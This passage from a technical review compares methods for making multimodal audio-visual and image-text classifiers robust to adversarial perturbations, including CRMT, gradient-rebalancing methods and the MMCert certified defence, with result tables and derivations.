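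Yang and colleagues also combined CRMT with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples. Accuracy under joint PGD rose from 32.7% to 49.1% on Kinetics-Sounds and from 13.5% to 18.4% on VGGSound, but on UCF101 it went from 19.2% to 19.1%. Adding CRMT to ordinary training, adversarial training or mixup never changed UCF101 accuracy under this attack by more than half a point. The UCF101 encoders were pre-trained, so they may have had less undertraining to correct, but clean accuracy still rose by three to five points each time. This pattern would also appear if CRMT increased the Lipschitz constants along with the margins.

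On Kinetics-Sounds, UME-MMA and RMTL, which were designed mainly for missing inputs, reached 31.3% and 34.5% accuracy under joint PGD, compared with 46.8% for CRMT without adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that moves the combined features away from their clean position instead of raising the classification loss. Accuracy under this attack was 55.6% for CRMT, 58.8% for adversarial training alone and 68.9% for CRMT-AT, and the three methods ranked in the same order under PGD.

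It is hard to tell how strong the PGD attack was. CRMT-AT's accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds was 60.8% under the one-step attack and 60.2% under PGD, whereas in Tian and Xu's tests PGD reduced accuracy far more than a one-step attack did. The perturbations may have been so small that one step was nearly optimal, or PGD may have failed to find the worst ones. CRMT-AT did fairly well against stronger audio-visual attacks in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, coming second to their own defence.

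### Audio is still the weaker input

Among the three main ResNet18 comparisons, Yang and colleagues reported single-modality attacks only for Kinetics-Sounds, the dataset where CRMT gained most.

| Accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds (%) | Clean | Video attacked | Audio attacked | Video removed | Audio removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial training alone | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
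| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| CRMT-AT | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

The table uses PGD attacks. Compared with adversarial training alone, CRMT-AT raised worst-modality accuracy from 36.9% to 46.4%. Accuracy under the video attack also rose, so at this attack size CRMT-AT did not protect audio by making the model more vulnerable to video attacks.

Only part of CRMT-AT's improvement over adversarial training alone under the audio attack reflects greater robustness. Adversarial training alone kept 56% of its clean accuracy under this attack, and CRMT-AT kept 61%. If CRMT-AT had also kept 56%, its higher clean accuracy would still have raised accuracy under the attack by about 6 points. The remaining 3.5 points come from a larger share of correct predictions surviving the attack.

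For video, the share fell from 96% to 92%. If it had stayed at 96%, accuracy under the video attack would have been 73.4% instead of 69.8%. Some of the vulnerability appears to have shifted from audio to video. This did little harm because the network was much less vulnerable to the video attack to begin with.

Yang and colleagues say that CRMT-AT greatly reduces the gap between the modalities. They show accuracy curves over a range of attack sizes, but at size 1.0 the gap shrinks only from 26.3 to 23.4 points.

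With adversarial training alone, removing audio entirely lowered performance by 39.4 points, and removing video lowered it by 17.4. With CRMT-AT, the drops were 13.6 points for audio and 21.5 for video. The network had come to rely more on video, yet, surprisingly, the audio attack still caused a drop of 29.8 points and the video attack only 6.4.

CRMT without adversarial training also reversed the preference, and accuracy under the audio attack rose from 11.0% to 32.7%. Reducing the reliance on audio probably helped, as the theory predicts. But reliance cannot explain the remaining gap, since the network now depends more on the input that is harder to attack. The audio encoder may still have a large Lipschitz constant, which is also part of the bound and which $L_1$ does not reduce. An attack of size 1.0 may also disturb the sound more than the frames.

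CRMT's 32.7% accuracy under the audio attack is below the 36.9% from adversarial training alone, even though CRMT's clean accuracy was about ten points higher. The 32.7% is also only slightly above the 31.4% that Yang and colleagues measured for Tian and Xu's 2021 defence. That defence kept half of its 62.7% clean accuracy under the audio attack, while CRMT kept 43% of its own.

Adversarial training and CRMT overlap in what they fix. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training alone added 25.9 points under the audio attack and CRMT alone added 21.7, but the two combined (CRMT-AT) added 35.4, less than the 47.6 their separate gains add up to. CRMT-AT is still the best choice in the table because neither method alone reaches the same worst-modality accuracy.

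### What each step contributes

To test the parts of the method separately, Yang and colleagues trained five networks on UCF101: an ordinary one, one with only the perpendicular class vectors, two with one step each, and one with both steps. Each step improved robustness by itself, especially against larger attacks, and the two together worked best. The perpendicular vectors alone did not improve robustness.

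The ablation used UCF101, where full CRMT barely changed accuracy at the main attack size of 0.5. It shows which parts of CRMT help against larger attacks on that dataset, but not which step produced the large gains on Kinetics-Sounds.

Yang and colleagues also compared the vulnerability indicators of the two modalities for every pair of classes. Using perpendicular vectors changed which pairs were unbalanced but barely reduced the imbalance. Step 2 alone improved the balance only marginally, which they attributed to poor features in the neglected modality. Changing the weights cannot help much if one encoder provides little useful evidence. Step 1 improved the balance more, and adding step 2 after it helped further. The ratio of the two indicators is a flawed measure of robustness, as described earlier, because it can move closer to 1 when the stronger modality gets easier to attack.

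Repeating the two steps up to four times brought small further gains, and Yang and colleagues concluded that one round is enough. They tested this with the one-step attack, which seems unreliable at large sizes. After four rounds, accuracy fell only from 39.2% to 36.3% when the attack size rose from 1.0 to 3.0. A single step that long can overshoot the most damaging perturbations, so accuracy might have fallen much more under PGD.

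### Other networks and inputs

The size of the gain varied widely when Yang and colleagues changed the network. None of the comparisons below includes adversarial training.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean, ordinary | Clean, CRMT | Joint PGD, ordinary | Joint PGD, CRMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds, larger encoders (ResNet34) | 64.2 | 74.4 | 28.6 | 47.5 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, transformer for audio only | 55.4 | 58.1 | 21.0 | 27.1 |
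| Kinetics-Sounds, pre-trained transformer | 67.9 | 74.1 | 8.7 | 20.8 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, middle fusion | 66.9 | 67.4 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| UCF101, three inputs, no pre-training | 44.9 | 56.4 | 39.6 | 43.1 |

The results were similar with the larger ResNet encoders. CRMT again reduced the middle-fusion network's dependence on audio much more than it improved its robustness. The network's accuracy without audio rose from 20.3% to 31.7%, but its accuracy under the joint attack rose by only 1.5 points.

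The third input on UCF101 was the difference between successive frames. CRMT raised clean accuracy by 11.5 points but accuracy under the joint attack by only 3.5, so the attack lowered the CRMT network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the ordinary network's by 5.3. Pre-training the encoders raised CRMT's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 26.2%, so features that are better for classification are evidently not always harder to attack.

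Yang and colleagues also trained a multimodal transformer from scratch on VGGSound. Every token depends on both sound and picture, which breaks the theorem's assumption of separate encoders, so they applied only step 1. Accuracy under PGD on audio, the more damaging of the two single-modality attacks, rose from 22.8% to 23.7%, while accuracy under PGD on video fell from 43.1% to 42.8%. Under the joint PGD attack, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.0%. These small changes, from a single comparison, suggest that step 1 neither harms nor helps such a network much.

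Food101 pairs photographs of dishes with text and sorts them into 101 kinds of food. An ordinary network with separate image and text encoders reached 82.2% accuracy with both inputs, 78.3% without the image, and only 5.0% without the text. CRMT lowered accuracy without the image to 77.8% and raised accuracy without the text to 7.6%, so the network still performed very poorly when the text was missing.

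PGD on the image reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 72.8% and the CRMT network's to 73.1%. Yang and colleagues did not attack the text, because attacks like PGD make small continuous changes and words are discrete. Testing the text, the input on which both networks depend most, would require an attack that replaces words.

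## Methods that balance the inputs on clean data, tested under attack

Unlike CRMT, which was meant to make networks harder to attack, earlier rebalancing methods aimed to raise accuracy on clean data. As baselines for CRMT, Yang and colleagues attacked networks trained with three of these earlier methods: gradient blending, gradient modulation and prototypical rebalancing. On Kinetics-Sounds, these methods raised accuracy under an audio attack by less than five points. On UCF101, all three lowered accuracy under a joint attack.

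### How the three methods help the slower encoder

All three methods are designed to keep the slower encoder learning after the faster one has fitted the training data and the shared output error is close to zero.

Gradient blending, which Wang, Tran and Feiszli introduced in 2019, gives each modality a classifier and a loss of its own, alongside the loss for the fused prediction:

$$L=w_aL_a+w_vL_v+w_fL_f$$

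The video loss $L_v$ depends only on the video scores, so it stays large for as long as those scores are poor. The weights come from watching each branch over a stretch of training. Let $G_m$ be how far the branch's validation loss falls, which measures generalisation, and let $O_m$ be how much the gap between its validation and training losses widens, which measures overfitting. Then

$$w_m\propto\frac{G_m}{O_m^2}$$

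Suppose the audio branch's validation loss falls by 0.4 while its gap widens by 0.2, and the video branch's falls by 0.3 while its gap widens by 0.1. Dividing each fall by the square of the widening gives 10 for audio and 30 for video, so video gets three times the weight. The rule for the best joint radius has the same form, with weights proportional to $\zeta/\tau^2$. But gradient blending uses overfitting in place of the Lipschitz constant, so a modality that generalises well can get a large weight even if it is easy to attack.

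Gradient modulation, from Peng and colleagues in 2022, slows the encoder that is ahead. For each batch, it adds up the probabilities that audio's own scores give to the correct classes, does the same for video, and takes the ratio $R$ of the audio total to the video total. If $R$ is above 1, it multiplies the audio encoder's gradient by

$$k_a=1-\tanh(\alpha R)$$

and leaves the video encoder's gradient alone. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $R=3$, the audio encoder's gradient shrinks to 28% of its usual size. The video encoder gets no extra push and benefits only because the shared error takes longer to vanish. The version that Yang and colleagues tested also adds random noise to the gradients, which is meant to improve generalisation.

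Fan and colleagues had found that the dominant modality disturbs the direction of the slower encoder's updates as well as their size. Their prototypical rebalancing therefore gives the slower encoder a target that does not involve the other modality. For each class $k$, they average the modality's feature vectors over training examples to get a prototype $\mu^m_k$. The closer a clip's features lie to a prototype, the higher the probability of that class:

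$$q^m_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(-\|\varphi^m(x^m)-\mu^m_k\|_2\big)}{\sum_l\exp\big(-\|\varphi^m(x^m)-\mu^m_l\|_2\big)}$$

They compute $R$ from these probabilities. When audio is ahead, the loss becomes

$$L=L_f+\alpha\,\min(R-1,\,1)\,\big(-\log q^v_y(x)\big)$$

The added term pulls the video features of a wood-chopping clip towards the wood-chopping prototype and away from the prototypes of other classes. In the first few epochs, another term pushes the audio encoder towards less certain outputs, which slows its learning. Because the method uses only the features, it also works in networks whose scores do not split into an audio part and a video part.

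None of these formulas includes how sensitive an encoder is to changes in its input.

### Kinetics-Sounds: reliance changed more than vulnerability

The attacks on Kinetics-Sounds are the single-modality PGD attacks of size 1.0 from the CRMT comparison.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Video attacked | Audio attacked | Video removed | Audio removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
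| Gradient modulation | 65.1 | 62.4 | 11.6 | 46.3 | 20.7 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 68.9 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 48.4 | 31.5 |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 65.6 | 15.7 | 48.3 | 43.0 |

Gradient blending made the network rely almost equally on audio and video. Removing audio lowered accuracy by 27.4 points and removing video lowered it by 22.1, compared with 41.3 and 16.3 after ordinary training. But the audio attack lowered accuracy by 54.7 points, slightly more than the 53.3 points after ordinary training. The gap between accuracy under the two attacks fell only from 50.6 points to 49.9.

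Worst-modality accuracy still rose by 4.7 points with gradient blending and 4.2 with prototypical rebalancing. Higher clean accuracy would account for about one point of each gain if the same share of correct predictions had survived the attack. The rest came from an increase in that share, from 17% to 22% with both methods. Accuracy under the video attack also rose, so neither method made video the weaker modality at this attack size. Both gains were much smaller than the gain from adversarial training, which reached 36.9% under the audio attack with a clean accuracy of only 65.6%.

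Gradient modulation gained 0.6 points under the audio attack, but the network it trained depended on audio slightly more than the ordinary network did. The method did not balance the inputs, so this result is hard to count as a test of balance.

Under joint PGD, accuracy was 26.8% for ordinary training, 27.0% for gradient modulation, 33.1% for prototypical rebalancing and 34.4% for gradient blending. Under the attack that shifts the combined features, prototypical rebalancing scored higher than gradient blending (45.5% against 41.2%), and ordinary training scored 34.0%. Prototypical rebalancing may do well under this attack because it trains features to be close to their class average.

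### UCF101 and VGGSound: opposite results

On the other two datasets, Yang and colleagues report only joint attacks for these methods.

| Accuracy (%) | UCF101, clean | UCF101, one-step | UCF101, PGD | VGGSound, clean | VGGSound, one-step | VGGSound, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.2 | 50.6 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Gradient modulation | 74.3 | 49.2 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 19.0 | 6.9 |
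| Prototypical rebalancing | 74.2 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| Gradient blending | 78.4 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 17.4 |

On UCF101, all three methods matched or beat ordinary training on clean clips but did worse under attack. Gradient blending had the largest gain in clean accuracy and the largest loss under PGD, 22.6 points, which left its accuracy at less than half that of ordinary training. Its loss under the one-step attack was only 7.4 points, so testing with that attack alone would have understated the harm. The size of the clean gain does not predict the loss under attack, since prototypical rebalancing left clean accuracy unchanged and still lost 13.9 points under PGD.

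On VGGSound, gradient blending tripled accuracy under PGD. Yang and colleagues attribute its robustness to the separate losses, which train each modality better and so enlarge that modality's margin. This explanation fits the results on VGGSound and Kinetics-Sounds but does not explain the UCF101 result. The 0.3-point gain from prototypical rebalancing on VGGSound is small enough to be due to chance.

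### More margin or more sensitivity

The robustness bound allows both outcomes. A better-trained second encoder usually enlarges the second modality's margin, which raises the network's lead for the correct class. It can also make the decision more sensitive to changes in that input, which raises the modality's vulnerability indicator $\eta$.

Take the extreme case of a network that uses only audio, with a lead of $A$. Its joint radius is $A/\eta_a$. Suppose rebalancing brings in video, which adds $V$ to the lead and has an indicator $\eta_v$. The radius becomes

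$$\frac{A+V}{\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}}$$

and this is larger than before only if

$$\left(\frac{\eta_v}{\eta_a}\right)^2<\frac{2V}{A}+\left(\frac{V}{A}\right)^2$$

If video adds as much lead as audio already supplied, the joint radius grows as long as $\eta_v$ is less than about 1.7 times $\eta_a$. If video adds only half as much, the limit drops to about 1.1 times. Adding video makes the network more certain of the right answer on clean clips whether or not $\eta_v$ is below the limit, so clean accuracy cannot show whether the joint radius has grown.

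An attack on audio alone makes the network look more robust, because the audio radius becomes $(A+V)/\eta_a$. This is larger than before, no matter how fragile the video encoder is.

The losses on UCF101 are consistent with the rebalanced encoders having gained more sensitivity than margin, but Yang and colleagues do not isolate the cause. They report no separate attacks on the colour frame and the optical flow for these three methods, so it is unclear which input became easier to attack. The problem may not be specific to rebalancing. Under joint PGD on UCF101, Tian and Xu's defence scored 24.3% and mixup 19.2%, both below ordinary training. Of the six comparison methods, only adversarial training improved on ordinary training. The UCF101 encoders were pre-trained, and perhaps many changes to their later training make them more fragile. Single-modality attacks on each network, with estimates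 of $\eta$ for both inputs, would help to separate these explanations.

### Random noise gives different answers

Yang and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to both inputs on Kinetics-Sounds. Accuracy was 52.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with gradient blending and 48.0% with prototypical rebalancing, although both balancing methods had done better than ordinary training under PGD. Adversarial training made almost no difference under the noise (52.4%), although it had nearly doubled accuracy under joint PGD.

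Random noise spreads over every direction in which an input can change, so only a small part of it falls in the directions that most affect the network. An attack changes the input only in those directions. A method can therefore improve robustness to one while leaving robustness to the other unchanged or making it worse. Many later studies of rebalancing measure robustness with random noise, so their results are weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

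### Should the inputs count equally at all?

Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue that equal reliance on the modalities is the wrong target even on clean data. They started with CREMA-D, where the audio branch of a jointly trained network outperforms the video branch. Accuracy rose when they multiplied the audio encoder's gradient by five, a change that would be expected to worsen the imbalance and lower accuracy.

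Their proof treats the fused prediction as a weighted average of the two modalities' scores, with positive weights that add up to 1. It splits the expected error into a squared bias, a variance and a part that no model can remove. If the variances of the two sets of scores are $V_a$ and $V_v$, the variance of the average is

$$w_a^2V_a+w_v^2V_v$$

With $w_v=1-w_a$, setting the derivative to zero gives

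$$\frac{w_a}{w_v}=\frac{V_v}{V_a}$$

A model should rely on each modality in inverse proportion to the variance of its scores. If the video scores have three times the variance of the audio scores, audio should count three times as much as video. Equal weights are best only when the variances are equal.

The rule depends on strong simplifications. Its variance formula has no term for errors that the modalities share, although both encoders process the same clip and train on the same labels. With a covariance $C$ between the scores, the best ratio becomes $(V_v-C)/(V_a-C)$. If $V_a = 1$ and $V_v = 3$, a covariance of 0.5 raises this ratio from 3 to 5. The steadier modality should still get more weight, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

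The choice of weights also affects bias. Wei and colleagues leave bias out of that choice in their proof, on the grounds that only a negative weight could cancel it. That is true when both modalities err in the same direction, but even then positive weights change the size of the bias, which is smallest when all the weight goes to the less biased modality. If the modalities err in opposite directions, positive weights can cancel the bias completely.

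The proof also measures variance across clips, whereas the standard decomposition measures it across networks trained on different samples of data. A useful classifier has to give different scores to different clips, so low variance across clips is not good in itself.

The training method Asymmetric Representation Learning (ARL) replaces variance with the entropy of each modality's predicted probabilities, which is low when the prediction is confident. At each step, ARL compares the ratio of audio's confidence to video's with the ratio of training's current dependence on audio to its dependence on video, which it measures much as in gradient modulation. It boosts the audio encoder's gradient more if the confidence ratio is larger, and the video encoder's more otherwise. It never reduces either gradient below its original size.

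ARL also adds a separate loss for each modality, with equal weights, so it keeps part of the approach criticised in its paper. On CREMA-D, these losses alone raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, and gradient reweighting alone raised it to 70.2%. The full method reached 76.6%.

The clearest evidence of unequal reliance comes from AVE, a dataset of ten-second clips of 28 kinds of audio-visual event. Accuracy is 62.2% with sound alone and 31.4% with images alone.

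| Clean accuracy (%) | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.8 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| Gradient modulation | 64.3 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 65.1 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| Gradient blending | 68.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| ARL | 76.6 | 74.3 | 72.9 |

Gradient modulation and prototypical rebalancing lowered accuracy on AVE, which Wei and colleagues attribute to holding back the audio encoder. Gradient blending, which does not aim for equal reliance, raised accuracy slightly. During ARL training on AVE, the network's dependence on audio relative to video settled at about 3, where 1 would mean equal dependence. Wei and colleagues call this ratio optimal, but it is the value at which their two measured ratios met, not the result of comparing the accuracy of networks held at different ratios.

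The table also shows how much results for these baselines vary between studies. Prototypical rebalancing added 4.6 points of clean accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but almost nothing here. Differences of a point or two under attack may therefore not replicate in other studies either.

All of these ARL results are for clean data. The best balance against attacks can be very different, because a modality with low variance on clean data can still be easy to attack. When two modalities have equal margins, the bound gives the largest joint radius if the weights are inversely proportional to $\tau^2$. This resembles the ARL rule, with sensitivity in place of variance. Suppose the variances are 1 for audio and 3 for video, but the Lipschitz constants $\tau$ are 2 for audio and 0.5 for video. The variance rule gives audio three times the weight of video, while the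 bound gives video sixteen times the weight of audio.

*Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (Xu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea. Its method boosts each modality's gradient according to how much the network's predictions suffer without that modality and how much room it still has to improve. It also compresses the features of less useful modalities more strongly. Clean accuracy on AVE rose to 74.2%. On MVSA, a set of image-and-text posts labelled by sentiment, accuracy under heavy salt-and-pepper noise was 69.8%, against 61.0% for the best earlier method tested. The perturbations in these tests are random noise, although Xu and colleagues describe the tests as covering various attack strategies.

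### Teaching the weaker modality what to rule out

Multimodal Negative Learning, which Gong and colleagues published in 2025, lets the stronger modality guide the weaker one, but only on the wrong classes. If $p^s_k$ and $p^w_k$ are the probabilities that the stronger and weaker modality give to class $k$, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{neg}}=-\sum_{k\ne y}p^s_k\log p^w_k$$

The guidance loss treats $p^s$ as fixed, so it trains only the weaker modality. A modality counts as stronger on a clip only if it gives the correct class a higher probability and has a larger margin over the runner-up. If each modality leads on one measure, that clip gets no guidance. The full loss also includes the ordinary cross-entropy for the fused prediction and for each modality.

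Those other terms are essential because $L_{\text{neg}}$ alone is lowest when the weaker modality gives the correct class zero probability and matches the stronger one's proportions across the wrong classes. If the weaker modality's own cross-entropy is added at equal weight and the fused loss is ignored, the sum is lowest when the weaker modality's logit for the correct class exceeds its logit for each wrong class $k$ by $\log(1/p^s_k)$. This margin is 2.3 for a class to which the stronger modality gives a probability of 0.1, and 4.6 for one at 0.01. The weaker modality therefore learns larger margins over the classes that the stronger one rates as very unlikely.

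Larger margins raise Gong and colleagues' robustness bound, covered earlier, only if the Lipschitz constants do not also grow, and $L_{\text{neg}}$ does not limit those constants.

The tests used clean data and randomly corrupted data: Gaussian or salt noise on images, noise on audio, and blanked-out text. On MVSA with moderate Gaussian noise, the method raised the accuracy of plain late fusion from 63.5% to 74.0%. On CREMA-D it raised accuracy from 64.3% to 70.4%, but the baseline's accuracy varied by almost seven points between training runs, so that gain is less certain. Gains were much smaller, and sometimes absent, when the network already adjusted its weights for each example. Gong and colleagues suggest that such networks give the weaker modality little weight, so improving its margin changes little.

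Most of the method's gain in the same MVSA test came without restricting the guidance to wrong classes, the feature it is named for. Guidance on all classes reached 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for guidance on wrong classes only. Gong and colleagues leave bounds for adversarial settings to future work.

### Unequal reliance after training

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, argue that existing rebalancing methods address the undertraining of encoders but do not correct the network's uneven reliance on its inputs at inference. To measure this reliance, they removed each modality in turn, recorded how much the class scores changed, and scaled the results to average 1. On CREMA-D, their network's reliance was 1.6 for audio and 0.4 for video, whatever the level of noise in the video.

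Training their network with a separate loss for each modality was not enough to even out its reliance on them. But they measured this on their own network, not on networks trained with the three earlier methods. Of those methods, gradient blending left reliance nearly even in the removal tests on Kinetics-Sounds, while the networks trained with prototypical rebalancing and gradient modulation still lost about twice as much accuracy without audio as without video.

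The 2026 method corrects reliance at inference by dividing each modality's weight by its measured reliance and by an estimate of how noisy it is. For clean CREMA-D clips, this gives video a weight of 0.8 and audio 0.2. Multiplying these weights by the reliances, 0.4 for video and 1.6 for audio, gives 0.32 for both, so the two inputs count equally. Shicai Wei, the lead author of both studies, had rejected this balance in ARL a year earlier. On clean CREMA-D data, both studies report 58.8% for plain late fusion. The 2026 method reached 70.0% and ARL 76.6%.

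The correction helps with random noise. When Gaussian noise corrupted half of the CREMA-D data, the full method scored 67.5%, compared with 64.1% without the reliance correction and 49.5% for plain late fusion. The correction might not help against an attack, because the weights now depend on the input. The noise estimator learned from random Gaussian noise, so it might not detect a small, deliberate perturbation. An attacker could also try to make the clean input look noisy, so that the network gives more weight to the corrupted one.

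## Certificates with a separate budget for each input

Accuracy under PGD shows only that one attack failed, and the CRMT bound is a guarantee only if the Lipschitz constants are right. *MMCert* (CVPR 2024) avoids both problems. It certifies a prediction against any attacker who changes at most a set number of elements in each modality, such as eight video frames and eight audio values. The network receives only a small part of each input, which usually leaves out the attacker's changes.

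### Voting on random sub-samples

An element is the smallest piece of a modality that the attacker can change, such as a pixel or a video frame. Modality $i$ has $n_i$ elements, and the attacker may change up to $r_i$ of them in any way.

1. Draw $k_i$ elements at random from each modality, independently of the other modalities, and blank out the rest.
2. Run the network on this sub-sample and record its prediction as a vote.
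3. Repeat many times and choose the class with the most votes.
4. From the votes, estimate a lower limit $p_A$ on the probability that a random sub-sample yields the winning class, and an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability that it yields the runner-up.
5. Calculate the probability $s$ that a sub-sample avoids every altered element:

$$s=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The paper writes $e_i$ for $n_i-r_i$, the number of elements the attacker leaves alone, so its formula is the same.

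The attack cannot change the votes from untouched sub-samples. In the worst case, every touched sub-sample used to vote for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. The winner then loses $1-s$ and the runner-up gains $1-s$. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the theorem therefore guarantees the prediction if

$$p_A-p_B\ \ge\ 2(1-s)$$

Suppose each modality has 1,000 elements and the attacker alters five in one of them. If the defence draws 50 elements from that modality, about 77% of sub-samples are untouched, and the winner needs a lead of 45 percentage points. If it draws 150, only 44% are untouched, and the winner would need an impossible lead of 111 points. The certificate fails whenever fewer than half the sub-samples are untouched, so the defence can draw at most 129 elements here.

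A clean modality contributes a factor of 1 to $s$, however much of it the defence draws. To guard against audio attacks alone, the defence could therefore use the whole video without lowering $s$. But a single altered video frame would then appear in every sub-sample, so the video would have no protection. Even if every sub-sample votes the same way, drawing 50 elements from a modality protects against at most 13 alterations there, and drawing 150 protects against at most four.

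A prediction can be protected against an attack on either modality alone without being protected against a joint attack. Suppose the defence draws 50 elements each from the audio and the video, and the attacker alters five in each. Only 60% of sub-samples are then untouched, and the prediction needs a lead of 80 points. With a lead of 60 points, it is safe from five changes to the audio or five to the video, but has no guarantee against both at once.

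The share drawn from a modality limits how much the network can rely on that modality, but does not measure how much the network relies on it. A network that ignored the audio would be immune to audio attacks, but the formula would still count the vote from every sub-sample with an altered audio element as lost. For a fixed number of drawn elements, rebalancing can therefore improve the certificate only by making the votes more consistent.

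### Emotion recognition

The first test used RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which 24 actors speak with different emotions. The network sorted clips into seven emotions and was tested on four actors who did not appear in training. Each 3.6-second clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 of what the paper calls audio frames. That is 22,050 audio frames per second, so each one is a single value of the sound wave.

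MMCert drew five video frames and 1,000 audio values for each of 100 sub-samples. Networks trained in the ordinary way do poorly on so little input, which is why MMCert also trained its networks on sub-samples.

The baseline was randomized ablation, a certificate for single images that also relies on sub-sampling. MMCert's developers extended it to two modalities by putting all the video frames and audio values in one list and drawing 3,000 elements from it. Against eight altered video frames and eight altered audio values, MMCert certified correct predictions for more than 40% of test clips, while randomized ablation certified none.

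The test used only 100 sub-samples, which exaggerates this difference. To get about four video frames, randomized ablation has to draw about 3,000 audio values, three times as many as MMCert. By the formula, 54% of its sub-samples are untouched, compared with 61% for MMCert, so it needs a lead of 92 points where MMCert needs 78. At the 99.9% confidence level used, even a unanimous vote of 100 sub-samples establishes a lead of less than 90 points, so randomized ablation could not have certified any clip, however good its network was. With a few hundred sub-samples it might have certified some, though it would still have needed the larger lead.

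The required lead also depends on the type of attack. Deleting elements removes some votes without replacing them with votes the attacker controls, so the required lead is only $1-s$. The table compares the leads, calculated from the theorem, for attacks on ten video frames and ten audio values.

| Attack | Lead needed (points) | Clips certified |
|---|---|---|
| Modify existing elements | 93 | 0% |
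| Add new elements | 78 | Over 40% |
| Delete elements | 46 | Over 60% |

With 100 sub-samples, certified accuracy against modification is again unavoidably zero. A unanimous vote of about 240 sub-samples would be enough to certify a clip, and in a separate test certified accuracy rose with the number of sub-samples.

All these results are for joint attacks. For attacks on one modality, the formula gives a limit of about ten altered video frames or 42 altered audio values, assuming 100 unanimous votes. The audio limit is higher by count but covers a far smaller share of the clip, since 42 audio values last about two thousandths of a second and ten frames last a third of a second.

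### Road segmentation and a moving budget

The second test used KITTI Road, where the network uses a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels, to decide which pixels of a street scene are road. MMCert certifies the label of each pixel separately, with a statistical correction that keeps the chance of wrongly certifying any pixel below 0.1%. It beat randomized ablation for every combination of budgets tested, on both pixel accuracy and the overlap between predicted and true road.

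MMCert then kept the total number of drawn pixels at 10,000 and varied how many came from each image. The table shows the formula's results for an attacker who alters 50 pixels in total.

| Colour / depth pixels drawn | Untouched: 25 colour, 25 depth altered | Untouched: 10 colour, 40 depth altered | Untouched: 40 colour, 10 depth altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
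| 7,500 / 2,500 | 58.3% | 68.5% | 49.5% |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 58.2% | 75.5% | 44.8% |

The experimental results match the table for the first two attacks. All three splits performed about equally well when the attacker could alter as many colour pixels as depth pixels. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels, drawing mostly from the colour image worked best.

An uneven split helps only if the attacker concentrates on the expected sensor. If the attacker switches to the colour image, both uneven splits fall below half and can certify nothing, because they have moved the weak point from depth to colour. The even split gives the same protection however the attacker divides the 50 changes.

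The main results on road data avoid this problem because the split changes with the attack. MMCert drew 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels when the attacker's depth budget was at least as large as the colour budget, and 4,000 colour and 6,000 depth pixels when the colour budget was larger. A car's designers would have to choose one split without knowing which sensor an attacker will prefer.

The certificates also cover only small attacks. With 9,000 colour pixels drawn, no certificate can cover more than 35 altered colour pixels, fewer than a six-by-six patch contains.

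### Counting changes or measuring their size

MMCert covers changes to a limited number of elements, while the CRMT bound covers changes of limited total size. In an image of 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.03 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.95, which a CRMT radius of 1 would cover but MMCert would not. Changing five pixels from black to white gives a length of 2.24, which is outside that radius but may be within MMCert's budget. PGD attacks on sound and video usually change almost every value slightly, so MMCert offers no guarantee against them. It is better suited to localized changes, such as a small sticker or a few corrupted frames.

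The guarantees also apply to different systems. The bound that Yang and colleagues proved covers one run of a late-fusion network with a linear classifier. MMCert works with any way of combining the inputs, including the attention-based fusion used on RAVDESS, but it protects only the vote over 100 or more predictions per input. The same network run once on the full input has no guarantee. MMCert's certificates also have a small, known chance of error, which the CRMT theorem itself does not.

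Despite these differences, the two conditions have nearly the same form. When the defence draws only a small share of each modality, MMCert's condition is approximately

$$\frac{k_a}{n_a}r_a+\frac{k_v}{n_v}r_v\ \le\ -\ln\Big(1-\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}\Big)$$

In the CRMT bound with separate budgets, the vulnerability indicator $\eta$ replaces the share of elements drawn, $k/n$, and the size of the perturbation replaces the number of altered elements. A designer can set $k/n$ exactly but has to estimate $\eta$.

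### Certificates from later work

Most certificates for models that combine images and text cover only the image. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages the encoded features of many copies of an image, each with random noise added, a technique called randomized smoothing. It certifies that a bounded change to the image cannot move its features too far, but sets no budget for the text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves text to future work because words have no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. A 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues describes certifying a whole fused system as still difficult.

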